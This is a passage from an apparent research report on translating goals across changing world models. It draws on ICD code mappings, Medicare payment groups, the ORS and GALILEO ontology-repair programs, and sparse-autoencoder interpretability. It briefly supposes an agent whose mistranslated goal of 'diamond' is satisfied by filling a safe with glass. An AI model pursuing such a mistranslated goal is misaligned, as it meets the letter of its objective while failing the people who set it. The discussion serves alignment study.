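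The three rows are alternatives, and the old code doesn't contain the information needed to choose among them. Someone with the patient's file can look it up, but an analyst who has only the codes must adopt a rule, such as always using the most common alternative.

Some entries translate one code into a combination of codes. The ICD-10 code for severe sepsis with septic shock translates into two ICD-9 codes, one for the sepsis and one for the shock, and a record needs both. The ICD-9 code for traumatic amputation of both feet doesn't specify whether each amputation was partial or complete. ICD-10 has separate codes for each foot and each degree, so the entry allows four pairs of codes.

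Some codes have no match in the other version. ICD-10 has codes for patients who took too little of a drug, and ICD-9 has nothing similar. *General Equivalence Mappings*, a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the ICD-9 procedure code for an autopsy as having no match in ICD-10.

Exact matches between ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes are rare. Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of ICD-9 codes map one-to-one to ICD-10. According to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, over 90% of the mappings in the 2009 backward table were approximate.

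As well as adding detail, ICD-10 drops or replaces some of what ICD-9 recorded. ICD-9 had seven codes for a primary tuberculosis infection, depending on how the laboratory had confirmed it, and ICD-10 has one. For spotting in pregnancy, ICD-9 recorded whether the patient had given birth during the episode of care, while ICD-10 records the trimester, so neither set of codes can be worked out from the other.

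### Tangled mappings

The two tables are not inverses of each other. The ICD-9 code for type 2 diabetes with kidney problems maps to three ICD-10 codes, but only one of those maps back to the old code alone. The other two name a specific kidney condition, so each maps back to the old code plus a second one.

In 2013, Andrew Boyd, Yves Lussier and colleagues measured how common such tangled mappings are. They called a mapping convoluted when links in both directions connect several old and new codes, so that a user cannot translate one code on its own. According to *Study: The Far-Reaching Implications of the ICD-10 Transition*, in the trade journal Becker's Hospital Review, about 5% of the mappings were convoluted in hematology and oncology, 42% in infectious disease, and 60% in obstetrics, psychiatry and emergency medicine. Boyd told Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology (2015) that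 specialists in non-cancerous blood diseases would have one of the easiest transitions.

A later study of emergency departments in Illinois found a lower share. HealthDay reports that Krive and colleagues classified 27% of 1,830 codes as convoluted and judged 23% of those mappings clinically incorrect. The incorrect mappings involved about 6% of all the codes but accounted for 8% of visits.

The share of affected codes can also overstate the problem. In *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, 43% of the codes that internists commonly use had mappings that could cause financial or administrative errors, but these codes accounted for only 14% of payments. Rheumatology was the hardest subspecialty to translate, with complex mappings in up to half of office visits.

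### Rewriting the payment groups

Medicare pays for a hospital stay mainly according to the patient's MS-DRG, a payment group for patients with similar conditions and treatments. A program called a grouper assigns the group from the patient's diagnoses, procedures, sex and discharge status. Some secondary diagnoses count as complications and raise the payment.

The designers of the ICD-10 version wanted each patient to fall into the same group as under ICD-9. They started with the GEMs and then judged the new codes individually, group by group.

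The translators ignored detail that ICD-10 added. If the old rules did not distinguish between two ways of reaching the site of an operation, they put the new codes for both in the same group. CMS's *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10* (2015) puts about 130,000 of 140,000 diagnosis and procedure codes in this easy category. Under the same policy, the diamond goal would count carbon-14 as carbon.

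The difficult cases were payment rules that relied on distinctions ICD-10 had dropped. ICD-9 had one code for an unspecified depressive disorder, which appeared in about 50 in 1,000 records and did not count as a complication. It had another for unspecified major depression, which appeared in about five in 1,000 and did count. Both became F32.9 in ICD-10. The designers treated F32.9 like the more common code, so it doesn't count as a complication, and some hospitals receive less for patients with major depression.

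### How many patients changed groups

Mills, Butler and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital Payments*, tested the rewritten rules on nearly 11 million hospital stays. They translated each ICD-9 record into ICD-10, ran the new grouper on it, and compared the result with the old group.

They also tested keeping the old rules and translating each new record back into ICD-9. An agent would do the same if it kept its old goal and translated every new state into the old terms. The table also includes the Medicare agency's later test of the rewritten rules.

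| Method | Year of data | Patients in a different group | Change in total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rules | 2009 | 1.68% | +0.05% |
| Keep the old rules, translate records back | 2009 | 3.66% | −0.34% |
| Rewrite the rules | 2013 | 1.07% | −0.04% |

Total payments in the first test were about $119 billion, so 0.34% is roughly $400 million and 0.05% is roughly $60 million. An update with 2010 data, in *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10* (Mills, Butler and colleagues, 2013), also found a change of −0.04%.

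Mills and colleagues explain that translating back did worse because whoever makes a map from new codes to old ones has to make one choice for each code and apply it everywhere, whereas someone who rewrites the rules can choose differently for each group. The map in their test was also the most favourable one available, because its makers had used hospital data to choose among alternatives. When the researchers used it with another grouping system, for which nobody had adapted it, 4.90% of patients changed groups.

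The test depended on translating the records carefully. Mills and colleagues looked at the whole record before choosing a code. For example, if a procedure code did not specify a part of the body, they took it from the main diagnosis. CMS found that using the forward table alone would have raised the share of patients assigned to a different group from 1.07% to 6.5% and left eight groups with no patients.

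These tests could miss errors in the GEMs, because the GEMs helped to produce both the rewritten rules and the translated records. If the GEMs linked an old code to the wrong new one, the test records would contain the wrong code, the rules would include it, and the patient would still be assigned to the right group. The error would appear only when a real coder used the correct code.

A fairer test has people code the same patient files in both systems. CMS describes a pilot that did this with 100 cases, in which 20 patients seemed to change groups. In 18 of these, one coder had noticed clinical facts that the other had missed. The other two changed because of differences between ICD-9 and ICD-10. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that disagreement between coders has a larger effect than the translation.

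### What happened after the switch

Ellis and colleagues examined real claims from 2010 to 2017, covering more than 18 million privately insured people each month. They studied three systems other than MS-DRGs that group diagnosis codes. One of them, HHS-HCC, helps determine how much money moves between competing health insurers.

People's health did not change overnight with the switch to ICD-10 in October 2015, so if a system had translated its categories well, the number of people in each should have changed little. But in both HHS-HCC and a second system, AHRQ-CCS, the number rose or fell by at least 20% in about one in six categories. The third system has 19 very broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and the number of people in each changed by less than 20%.

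The largest jumps that Ellis and colleagues describe have specific causes. The HHS-HCC category for heart attacks grew by 132%, mainly because the system had begun to include a type of heart attack called non-STEMI. The AHRQ-CCS category already included this type and barely changed.

The category for diabetes with chronic complications grew by 92%. ICD-10 has single codes that combine diabetes with another condition, such as low blood sugar, which ICD-9 coded separately. A patient with a combined code counts as having a complication, which was not necessarily true of a patient with two separate codes.

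Tests on translated records could not have shown how doctors and coders would use the new codes. Mills and colleagues had warned that their estimate did not account for changes in hospitals' coding practices.

### Definitions of patient groups

Researchers who study a disease in medical records often define it as a list of codes and select every patient who has at least one of them. Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, tested how well nine such lists work after translation. They translated the lists from ICD-9 into the clinical terminology SNOMED CT, not ICD-10, and ran them on the records of a New York hospital system with over five million patients.

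The researchers compared an expert's translation with several automatic ones. The simplest automatic one replaced each code with its SNOMED counterpart. Another also added every narrower term below that counterpart in the hierarchy. The table shows how many patients each version wrongly included or left out, based on records coded in both ICD-9 and ICD-10.

| Disease | Correct patients | Expert | Automatic, counterparts only | Automatic, with all narrower terms |
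|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 75,626 | 0 | 0 | 1,332 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 27,935 | 23 | 175 | 943 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 126,828 | 33 | 1,520 | 1,317 |
| Appendicitis | 9,920 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 14,547 | 19 | 1,378 | 1,359 |
| Cataract | 50,953 | 41 | 65 | 2,451 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 9,793 | 25 | 25 | 25,151 |

The expert's error was never above 0.26%. Neither automatic method was reliably better than the other. Adding narrower terms fixed the appendicitis list, but for rheumatoid arthritis it brought in so many other patients that 72% of the group did not belong.

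The "correct" groups in this table partly reflect the researchers' judgement, because the researchers decided which ICD-10 codes the original definitions should cover while writing the expert translations. A second comparison avoids this problem by using only ICD-9 records and the original lists. In that comparison, the expert translations designed to copy those lists had errors below 0.15%, so the good result does not depend on the researchers' choices.

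These errors are also small compared with others in medical records. Hripcsak and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% of diagnosis codes are already wrong. But they could not prove that the few misplaced patients were unimportant to a study. The expert work took between an hour and two days per definition.

Translation sometimes exposed mistakes in the original. One definition of heart failure was meant to exclude anyone who might have the disease, but it listed only codes under a single heading. Searching the SNOMED hierarchy also turned up heart failure codes under other headings. A translation that closely copied the old list missed 1,332 patients whom the researchers thought it should have caught.

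British researchers tried a more ambitious simplification in *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*. They replaced each list of older British codes with one SNOMED concept and everything below it, and could do this for 257 of 276 diseases. Only 29 of the replacements selected exactly the same patients as the original lists. The F-measure, computed over patients instead of correspondences, was above 0.9 for 135 of the replacements.

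A translated definition also needs maintenance. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 definitions in a shared research library and found that vocabulary updates had affected 343 of them. New mappings had added 2,665 related source codes to the definitions, and 854 codes had dropped out.

### Why test on patients rather than on codes

The attention deficit example shows how much one correspondence can matter. The original list included ICD-9 code 314.0 but excluded the more specific 314.00, for attention deficit without hyperactivity. Both translate to the same SNOMED code, so a translated list has to include both or neither. The automatic methods included the shared code and wrongly selected 1,359 patients. The experts left the shared code out because insurers don't pay for 314.0 and few records were likely to contain it. Their list missed only 19 patients.

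Scoring the correspondences would not help with this choice, because the links from 314.0 and 314.00 to the SNOMED code may both be correct. The problem is that the definition treats the two old codes differently. Even if a scorer marked one link wrong, it would count as one error in a list of seven codes, whether it affected 19 patients or 1,359.

Correspondence scores can also exaggerate a problem. When Mills and colleagues translated their records, they chose at random among the remaining alternatives for about 19% of the codes. Many of these choices must have been wrong about details such as left or right. These errors could not affect the payment group, because the rewritten rules ignored every detail that ICD-9 lacked.

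Other errors have no effect on the result because patients often have several related codes. For rheumatoid arthritis, the experts had to accept an unwanted code for juvenile arthritis of the right shoulder, but including it did not change which patients they selected.

Testing on cases can also miss changes. In the 2013 data, 0.41% of patients moved to better-paid groups and 0.66% to worse-paid ones. That is over 100,000 patients in about ten million records, yet total payments barely changed because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. A balanced total may be enough for a budget office, but a researcher who needs the right patients has to compare the groups person by person.

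The cases must also include the situations where the old and new rules could differ. Medicare could use millions of real hospital stays, but the diamond system's records might contain no stone rich in carbon-14.

### ICD-11

The World Health Organization has recommended only ICD-11 since 2022 and expects developed countries to need at least five years to introduce it. Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* that, as of March 2024, there had been pilot projects but various countries had yet to adopt ICD-11 in practice.

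Like Mills and colleagues, Nikiema and colleagues have already tested rules on translated records. They translated all the diagnoses from 337,167 stays at a Boston hospital into ICD-11 and recalculated two scores that measure how seriously ill a patient is from other conditions. Researchers use these scores to predict deaths and the length of hospital stays.

| Original codes | Score | Average before | Average in ICD-11 | Correlation |
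|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10-CM | Charlson | 1.78 | 1.92 | 0.74 |
| ICD-10-CM | Elixhauser | 6.52 | 7.44 | 0.77 |
| ICD-9-CM | Charlson | 1.37 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| ICD-9-CM | Elixhauser | 5.40 | 7.39 | 0.62 |

Both scores rose although the patients were the same. The increase was larger for the ICD-9 records, which had to be translated into ICD-10 and then into ICD-11. The extra step may have added errors, but the difference could also be because the two sets of records came from different hospital stays.

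Part of the increase may come from how the researchers built the new scores. They gave each ICD-11 code the illness category of the ICD-10 codes that map to it. If several ICD-10 codes map to the same ICD-11 code and only one of them belongs to a category, every patient with that ICD-11 code could be placed in the category. Unlike the designers of the Medicare groups, the researchers did not then adjust the scoring rule code by code to restore its old results.

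## ORS and GALILEO: programs that repair their own ontology

Experts had several years to rewrite Medicare's payment rules before the new codes took effect. An AI system that revises its world model while working has to make such changes itself. Two programs from the University of Edinburgh do part of this. The Ontology Repair System (ORS) changes its ontology when one of its plans fails, and GALILEO changes theories of physics that conflict with observations.

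### Learning from a failed plan

*Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* (McNeill and Bundy, 2007) describes a planning agent that pursues a goal with the help of other programs, such as one that registers people for a conference. For each action, the agent's ontology includes a rule that lists the action's effects and the preconditions that must hold before another program will carry it out. A planner uses these rules to find a series of actions that leads to the goal.

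ORS treats a failed step as a sign that the ontology is wrong, because the plan would work if the ontology were accurate. It diagnoses the error, changes the ontology and plans again from scratch. It repeats this until the agent reaches the goal or can no longer form a plan.

A matcher usually starts with two complete ontologies and leaves both unchanged. ORS has only the other programs' questions and answers as evidence of their ontologies, and it repairs only the part of its own ontology that caused the failure.

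Most of ORS's repairs change the ontology's signature, which is the language for making statements. It specifies the predicates (properties and relations), the number of arguments each one takes, and the types of those arguments. Changing the signature can change what the agent is able to state, which deleting a false statement would not do.

### Booking a conference trip

In the main example, the agent has to submit a researcher's paper to a conference and arrange for the researcher to attend. Its first plan is to send the paper, register, and book accommodation.

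The publication program sends the agent a query to check whether the paper is a PDF. The paper is in PostScript, another document format, so the agent answers no, and the program rejects the request. The agent's rule for sending papers did not mention a format. ORS adds PDF format to the rule's preconditions, and the new plan starts by converting the paper to PDF.

Sending the paper now works, but registration fails. The agent's ontology records its money as (Money PA 100), meaning that the planning agent, PA, has 100 units. The registration program queries (Money PA Credit-Card ?Amount), with an extra argument for the method of payment. ORS adds this argument to the definition of "Money" and to every fact that uses "Money". After checking that it can pay by credit card, the agent makes a third plan, which succeeds.

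### From a question to a repair

ORS calls a question surprising if it does not match any precondition in the agent's rule for the action. When a step fails, ORS compares the last surprising question with those preconditions. The main possibilities are:

| Difference | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same predicate, different number of arguments | Add or remove an argument | "Money" gains a payment method |
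| Same predicate, argument of another type | Change the argument's type | "Submit" applies to any item, not only papers |
| Same arguments in another order | Reorder them | The conference comes before the author |
| Broader or narrower predicate | Replace the predicate | "Money" becomes "Dollars" |
| No related predicate | Add a precondition | The paper must be a PDF |

ORS learns less when a program rejects a request without asking anything. It then checks whether it contacted the right program and whether that program confirms that the known preconditions hold. If both are true, its rule for the action must lack a precondition, but ORS cannot find out which one. It marks the rule as incomplete and stops using it, so the agent can no longer plan that action even when the missing condition holds.

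ORS can also misdiagnose a change of name. If another program uses an unfamiliar name for a predicate the agent already knows, ORS usually adds it as a new precondition. McNeill and Bundy accept this because a rule with too many preconditions is still safe to use when they all hold. However, ORS never removes unnecessary preconditions, because they do not make a plan fail.

### Filling the gaps in old facts

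When ORS adds an argument to "Money", all its old facts about money lack a value for that argument. ORS gets the value "Credit-Card" for one fact from the registration program's question. It puts placeholders in the others and does not use those facts in planning. McNeill and Bundy explain that only a human user could guarantee the right values.

In McNeill's doctoral thesis on ORS, *Dynamic Ontology Refinement* (2006), the system fills the placeholders with a default value or, if there is none, with the first individual of the right type. The thesis gives the example of a developer who records only amounts and owners because all the money is in dollars. If "Money" later gains an argument for currency, the right value for every old fact is "dollars", but only the developer knows this, so an arbitrary choice could record 100 dollars as 100 yen.

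Removing an argument also loses information. If ORS drops the currency from "Agent1 has 100 dollars" and later reverses the repair, it gets back only "Agent1 has 100" with a placeholder for the currency.

McNeill also discusses how many rules a repair should change. If one action turns out to require dollars, the agent's other rules about money may still be correct. ORS therefore replaces "Money" with "Dollars" only in the rule that failed, and changes the others only after further failures.

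### Does ORS rewrite its goal?

McNeill and Bundy describe repairs to predicates, facts and action rules, but no step that rewrites the goal. In McNeill's account of the program, the user enters the goal once and the planner reuses it after each repair. An example goal is (PresentedAtConference Researcher Ai-Conf My-Paper).

This goal survives the repairs in the booking example because it doesn't depend on anything they change. It requires a paper but doesn't specify a format, so converting the file doesn't affect it. The new argument for the payment method doesn't affect it either, because how the agent pays has no bearing on what the researcher presents.

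A repair to a predicate in the goal would be harder to handle. Suppose the goal were (Money PA 500), and ORS then added a currency argument to "Money". The goal would no longer fit the new definition. If ORS treated the goal like an old fact and inserted a placeholder, somebody would have to decide whether 500 yen was enough. If ORS filled in a default, it would make that decision without consulting the user. This is de Blanc's problem on a very small scale, and ORS has no special method for it.

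Plan failure would not reliably expose a badly translated goal either. If the diamond system translated "diamond" as "contents of the safe", its plan to fill the safe with glass could succeed at every step. No other program would reject a request, so ORS would not start a diagnosis.

### What ORS assumes about the other programs

ORS works only if the agent and the other programs have similar ontologies, typically versions of one original that have since changed in different ways. The programs must be honest and helpful and use the same message format. ORS also fixes errors one at a time, so it fails when several changes interact.

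Whenever the agent and another program disagree, ORS changes the agent's ontology. McNeill and Bundy consider this plausible because the other program controls the service the agent needs. A registration program, for example, determines which payments it accepts but not what the user wants, so a repair that is sensible for an action rule could be wrong for a goal.

Even for action rules, the other program's version may be unusual. McNeill notes that later conversations may show it was unwise to adopt it, so ORS keeps a list of its repairs.

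### How many real changes could it repair?

McNeill and Bundy first tested ORS on seven ontologies, giving the planning agent a slightly different version of each than the other programs had. Three were existing ontologies that they adapted for planning. The other four came from planning scenarios, for which they had to invent the differences. ORS repaired every kind of mismatch it was designed to handle.

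They then compared successive versions of large real ontologies. For each difference, they judged whether ORS could diagnose and repair it if it caused a plan to fail.

| Differences counted | Share ORS could repair |
|---|---|
| All | 38.8% |
| Without changes to comments and formatting, or unclear cases | 45.0% |
| Also without changes outside ORS's restricted language, or that planning cannot reveal | 70.8% |

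Nearly 9% of all the differences were arbitrary changes or combinations of interacting changes, which McNeill and Bundy had deliberately left out of the project. ORS could have handled another 6.5% with minor additions. Only two differences needed abilities that ORS lacked for other reasons, and in one of these an individual had become a type.

For an agent with a changing world model, 45.0% is a fairer figure than 70.8%. The higher figure leaves out comments, which don't matter to such an agent, but it also leaves out roughly 31% of all the differences, including every case in which an object disappeared from the ontology. Disappearing objects cause the trouble in the diamond example. Even the 45.0% is the share of differences that ORS could repair if a plan exposed them, and many would never come up in a plan.

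The evaluation had another weakness. Bundy reports in *Automating Signature Evolution in Logical Theories* that the researchers had too few ontologies with versions from before and after a change, and too few records of the faults and how people had fixed them. So they turned to physics, where historians have documented many such changes.

### Where's my stuff?

Some mistakes in physics come from the representation rather than from a false belief. McNeill and Bundy describe an experiment by Andreas diSessa in which first-year students at MIT imagined dropping a ball. At the moment the ball stops against the floor, it has no energy of motion or height, and the students had difficulty saying where the energy had gone. The energy is stored in the ball's squashed shape, but the students had pictured the ball as a point, which has no shape to squash. They could not state the right answer until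 they changed the picture.

GALILEO makes changes of this kind using repair plans, each of which combines a test for one type of conflict with the changes that resolve it. *Towards Ontology Evolution in Physics* (Bundy and Chan, 2008) describes these plans. The program starts with at least two small theories, one used to make predictions and one that contains observations. Each is consistent, but they contradict each other.

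The program has to keep the theories separate during diagnosis. *A Higher-Order Approach to Ontology Evolution in Physics* (Lehmann, Chan and Bundy, 2013) points out that a merged theory would be contradictory, so the program could prove the conditions for every repair plan and the tests could not show which plan applied.

The best-known plan is called "Where's my stuff?". Bundy (2013), in the slides *Theory Evolution in Physics*, gives its trigger, which has three parts:

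- From the predictive theory, the program can prove that stuff(s) = v₁.
- From the observations, it can prove that stuff(s) = v₂.
- v₁ is greater than v₂.

Here "stuff" stands for any function, such as heat or energy, and s for whatever the function applies to. The plan assumes that the observers missed something. It splits the old function into a total, a visible part and an invisible part, with the definition

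stuff_invisible(s) = stuff(s) − stuff_visible(s)

The program keeps the name "stuff" in the predictive theory, where it now means the total, and replaces it with "stuff_visible" throughout the observations. The contradiction disappears because v₁ and v₂ are now values of two different functions.

Bundy applies this to the discovery of latent heat. Before Joseph Black's experiments in the eighteenth century, people did not distinguish heat from temperature. Melting ice absorbs heat, but its temperature does not rise. A theory with only one word for both quantities implies that Heat(H₂O, Melt) is greater than 0, but it is observed to be 0.

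The trigger matches, so the program replaces "Heat" in the observations with a new function, "Temp". It also defines the latent heat of fusion, LHF, for an object o and an event e:

LHF(o, e) = Heat(o, e) − Temp(o, e)

For melting ice, the last term is 0, so all the absorbed heat is latent. The formula is a simplification, since heat and temperature have different units and strictly can't be subtracted from each other.

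### Which new term replaces the old one?

When a function is split, each occurrence of the old function must be replaced with one of the new ones, and Bundy found that in both programs it is not always clear which. The old theory may not contain the answer, because the people who wrote it had no reason to draw the distinction.

GALILEO's repair plan renames each occurrence of "heat" according to the theory it appears in. In the predictive theory it becomes total heat, and in the observations it becomes temperature. Bundy notes that keeping several small theories makes this possible, because the program can treat all the occurrences in one theory alike.

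GALILEO's rule does not cover goals, because a goal is neither a prediction nor an observation. Suppose a machine built before Black's discovery has the goal of raising the heat of a tub of ice that is at its melting point. Melting half the ice is progress if "heat" becomes total heat, but achieves nothing if it becomes temperature.

Bundy also wants repairs to be minimal, and adapts a standard test from logic. If φ is a statement in the language of the old theory O, and ν is the repair, then the test requires that

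ν(O) proves ν(φ) if and only if O proves φ

The repaired theory should prove the translation of every statement the old theory proved, and of no other statement in the old language. "Where's my stuff?" passes this test for each of the two theories separately. The test does not help with the tub of ice, because renaming "heat" throughout a theory would preserve all its proofs whether the new name was "total heat" or "temperature".

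### Dark matter or modified gravity

A single conflict can also have more than one repair. For example, two of GALILEO's plans apply to a conflict about the speeds of stars in spiral galaxies. Newtonian mechanics predicts that stars far from the centre move more slowly than those closer in, but astronomers found that the speeds are almost constant.

"Where's my stuff?" attributes the difference between the observed and predicted speeds to unobserved matter, so the repaired theory has a halo of dark matter around the visible galaxy. With latent heat, the plan used its usual assignment, in which the prediction describes the total and the observations describe the visible part. It reverses that assignment here because the observed speeds are higher than the predicted ones. The observations now describe the whole galaxy, and the old prediction describes only its visible part.

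The other plan, Inconstancy, applies when a quantity should be constant but its observed value varies with something else. It adds that other thing as an argument. Here the quantity is the gravitational constant G, which is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in the old theory. To fit the observed speeds, G would need different values for stars with different accelerations. The plan therefore makes G depend on the star s:

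G(s) = F(6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, Acc(s))

Acc(s) is the star's acceleration, and the program finds the function F by fitting a curve to the observations. The result is a version of modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which explains the speeds without dark matter. The same plan turns Boyle's law into the ideal gas law by adding temperature.

GALILEO had no method for choosing between these repairs. Bundy hoped that the continuing debate among physicists would help the researchers develop one. The choice would affect any goal that refers to the mass of a galaxy. If dark matter exists, "the mass of the galaxy" could mean either the visible mass or a much larger total, so someone has to decide which one the goal refers to. Under MOND there is no dark matter halo, so the phrase doesn't have this ambiguity.

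A repair can also remove a contradiction and still be false. Bundy lists the orbit of Mercury among the successful applications of "Where's my stuff?". The orbit shifts slightly more than Newtonian mechanics predicts, and the plan explains this by adding a planet. Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed the same planet and searched for it, but it does not exist. General relativity later explained the shift. An agent that had rewritten its goal to include the new planet would have had to rewrite it again.

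### Merging, automation and later work

*Ontology Evolution in Physics* (Chan, 2013) describes five repair plans. One of them, Unite, merges two things that turn out to be the same, such as the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. A merger is easier than a split because each old name has only one possible replacement. But if an agent placed a high value on visiting the morning star and none on visiting the evening star, its translated goal would give the same trip two different values.

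According to Lehmann and colleagues, GALILEO matches the triggers and makes the repairs automatically, but a person has to guide the mathematical reasoning inside each theory. There are a vast number of ways to fit "stuff" to the symbols in a theory, but Bundy describes rules that filter out those with no physical meaning, which usually leaves a small number of alternative repairs.

Bundy later worked with Xue Li on the ABC repair system, which handles simpler logical theories than GALILEO does. ABC stands for abduction, which adds missing assumptions; belief revision, which removes or weakens false ones; and conceptual change, which alters the theory's language. The user lists statements that the theory should prove and statements that it should not, and the system looks for repairs that satisfy both lists. The designers of the diamond system could use such lists to record whether a crystal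 of carbon-14 counts as diamond, but only once they had a term for carbon-14.

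## Features inside neural networks: what a matcher has to work with

ORS and GALILEO could repair their ontologies because people had written them as lists of named predicates and rules. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of numerical weights. If such a network contains a model of the world, nobody has written down the terms of that model.

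The matchers described so far relied on a fixed list of terms, names for those terms, shared instances, axioms that rule out some matches, and a reference alignment for scoring the result. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have partial substitutes for most of these.

### Splitting activations into features

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Some of these numbers are the outputs of individual neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poorly suited to be the terms a matcher works with, although they are the obvious candidates. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

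One explanation is that a network has more concepts than neurons and represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that searches for such directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f(x), most of which are zero. Its decoder then uses these strengths to reconstruct x:

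f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The SAE learns the weights W and b. The function σ removes negative values, and in the TopK version it also sets all but the k largest values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty for having many active features, and λ determines how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the one using the third direction because it needs only one active feature.

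In one small model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

### Does the list of terms stay the same?

A published ontology has the same classes for everyone who downloads it, but an SAE's list of features depends on how researchers train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of two runs one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both led to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

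Two runs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Runs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, shared only 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each run appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched features were still meaningful. One run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words.

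The overlap was greater with smaller dictionaries (sets of features) and longer training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can make SAEs much more consistent, and report an average similarity of 0.80 over all matched pairs for TopK SAEs. That average can be high even if many pairs fall below 0.7, so it is compatible with the 30% figure. But the two papers disagree about TopK, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than an older design.

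Song and colleagues also used artificial data with 16 known features. TopK SAEs recovered these almost exactly, with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. But the team had configured the SAEs with the correct number of features and the 
number active at once, which nobody knows for a real network.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the language model GPT-2. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had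 been missing information.

Researchers tested whether features divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a large first one. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, German and words that start with E. These splits are approximate, because the second SAE explained about 55% of the variation in the first SAE's feature directions.

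A larger dictionary may also combine concepts that a smaller one keeps apart. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE may learn six features, one per colour and one per shape. A larger one may learn nine, one per combination, such as "blue square", because then only one feature has to be active at a time. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. The designers of a goal would have to choose the size before they knew which distinctions the goal would need.

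### Neurons as terms

A network has the same neurons however researchers study it. In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on what counts as one job.

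In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another, so this doesn't mean that each neuron has a single meaning.

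*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of terms as SAE features. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, found that the number of neurons a model must keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged rises from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. A concept such as "carbon atom" could therefore correspond to an expression built from many neurons, and matchers are poor at finding such complex correspondences even between written ontologies.

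The list of neurons is also fixed for only one network. If an agent replaces its network with a newly trained one, somebody still has to match the new neurons to the old ones.

### Names written by a machine

Neither neurons nor SAE features come with labels, so researchers have a language model write them. The model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common. To test the description, a second model uses it to judge whether the feature is active in other passages.

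Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports 95% accuracy for neuron descriptions written by AI agents that could run experiments on the network. The test was to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is fairly easy. For example, it is much easier to distinguish passages about Colorado from random text than from passages about Utah. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict a neuron's activation at each token. For strong activations, these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

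A description can also be right about what activates a neuron but miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers when it activates but does not mention John.

A matcher that compares descriptions of neural network features has weaker evidence than one that compares labels in an ontology. The label "alveolar epithelium" records what the ontology's authors meant by the class, but a feature's description is a hypothesis about what the feature represents, based on a sample of texts.

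### Matching features by their activations

Two networks can read the same texts, which gives a matcher shared instances like those PARIS uses. For each feature, a program records the activation at every token. It then computes the correlation for each pair of features from the two networks:

ρ = E[(v − μᵥ)(w − μ_w)] / (σᵥ σ_w)

Here v and w are the activations of the two features, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature's activation, and E is the average over all tokens. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall together exactly.

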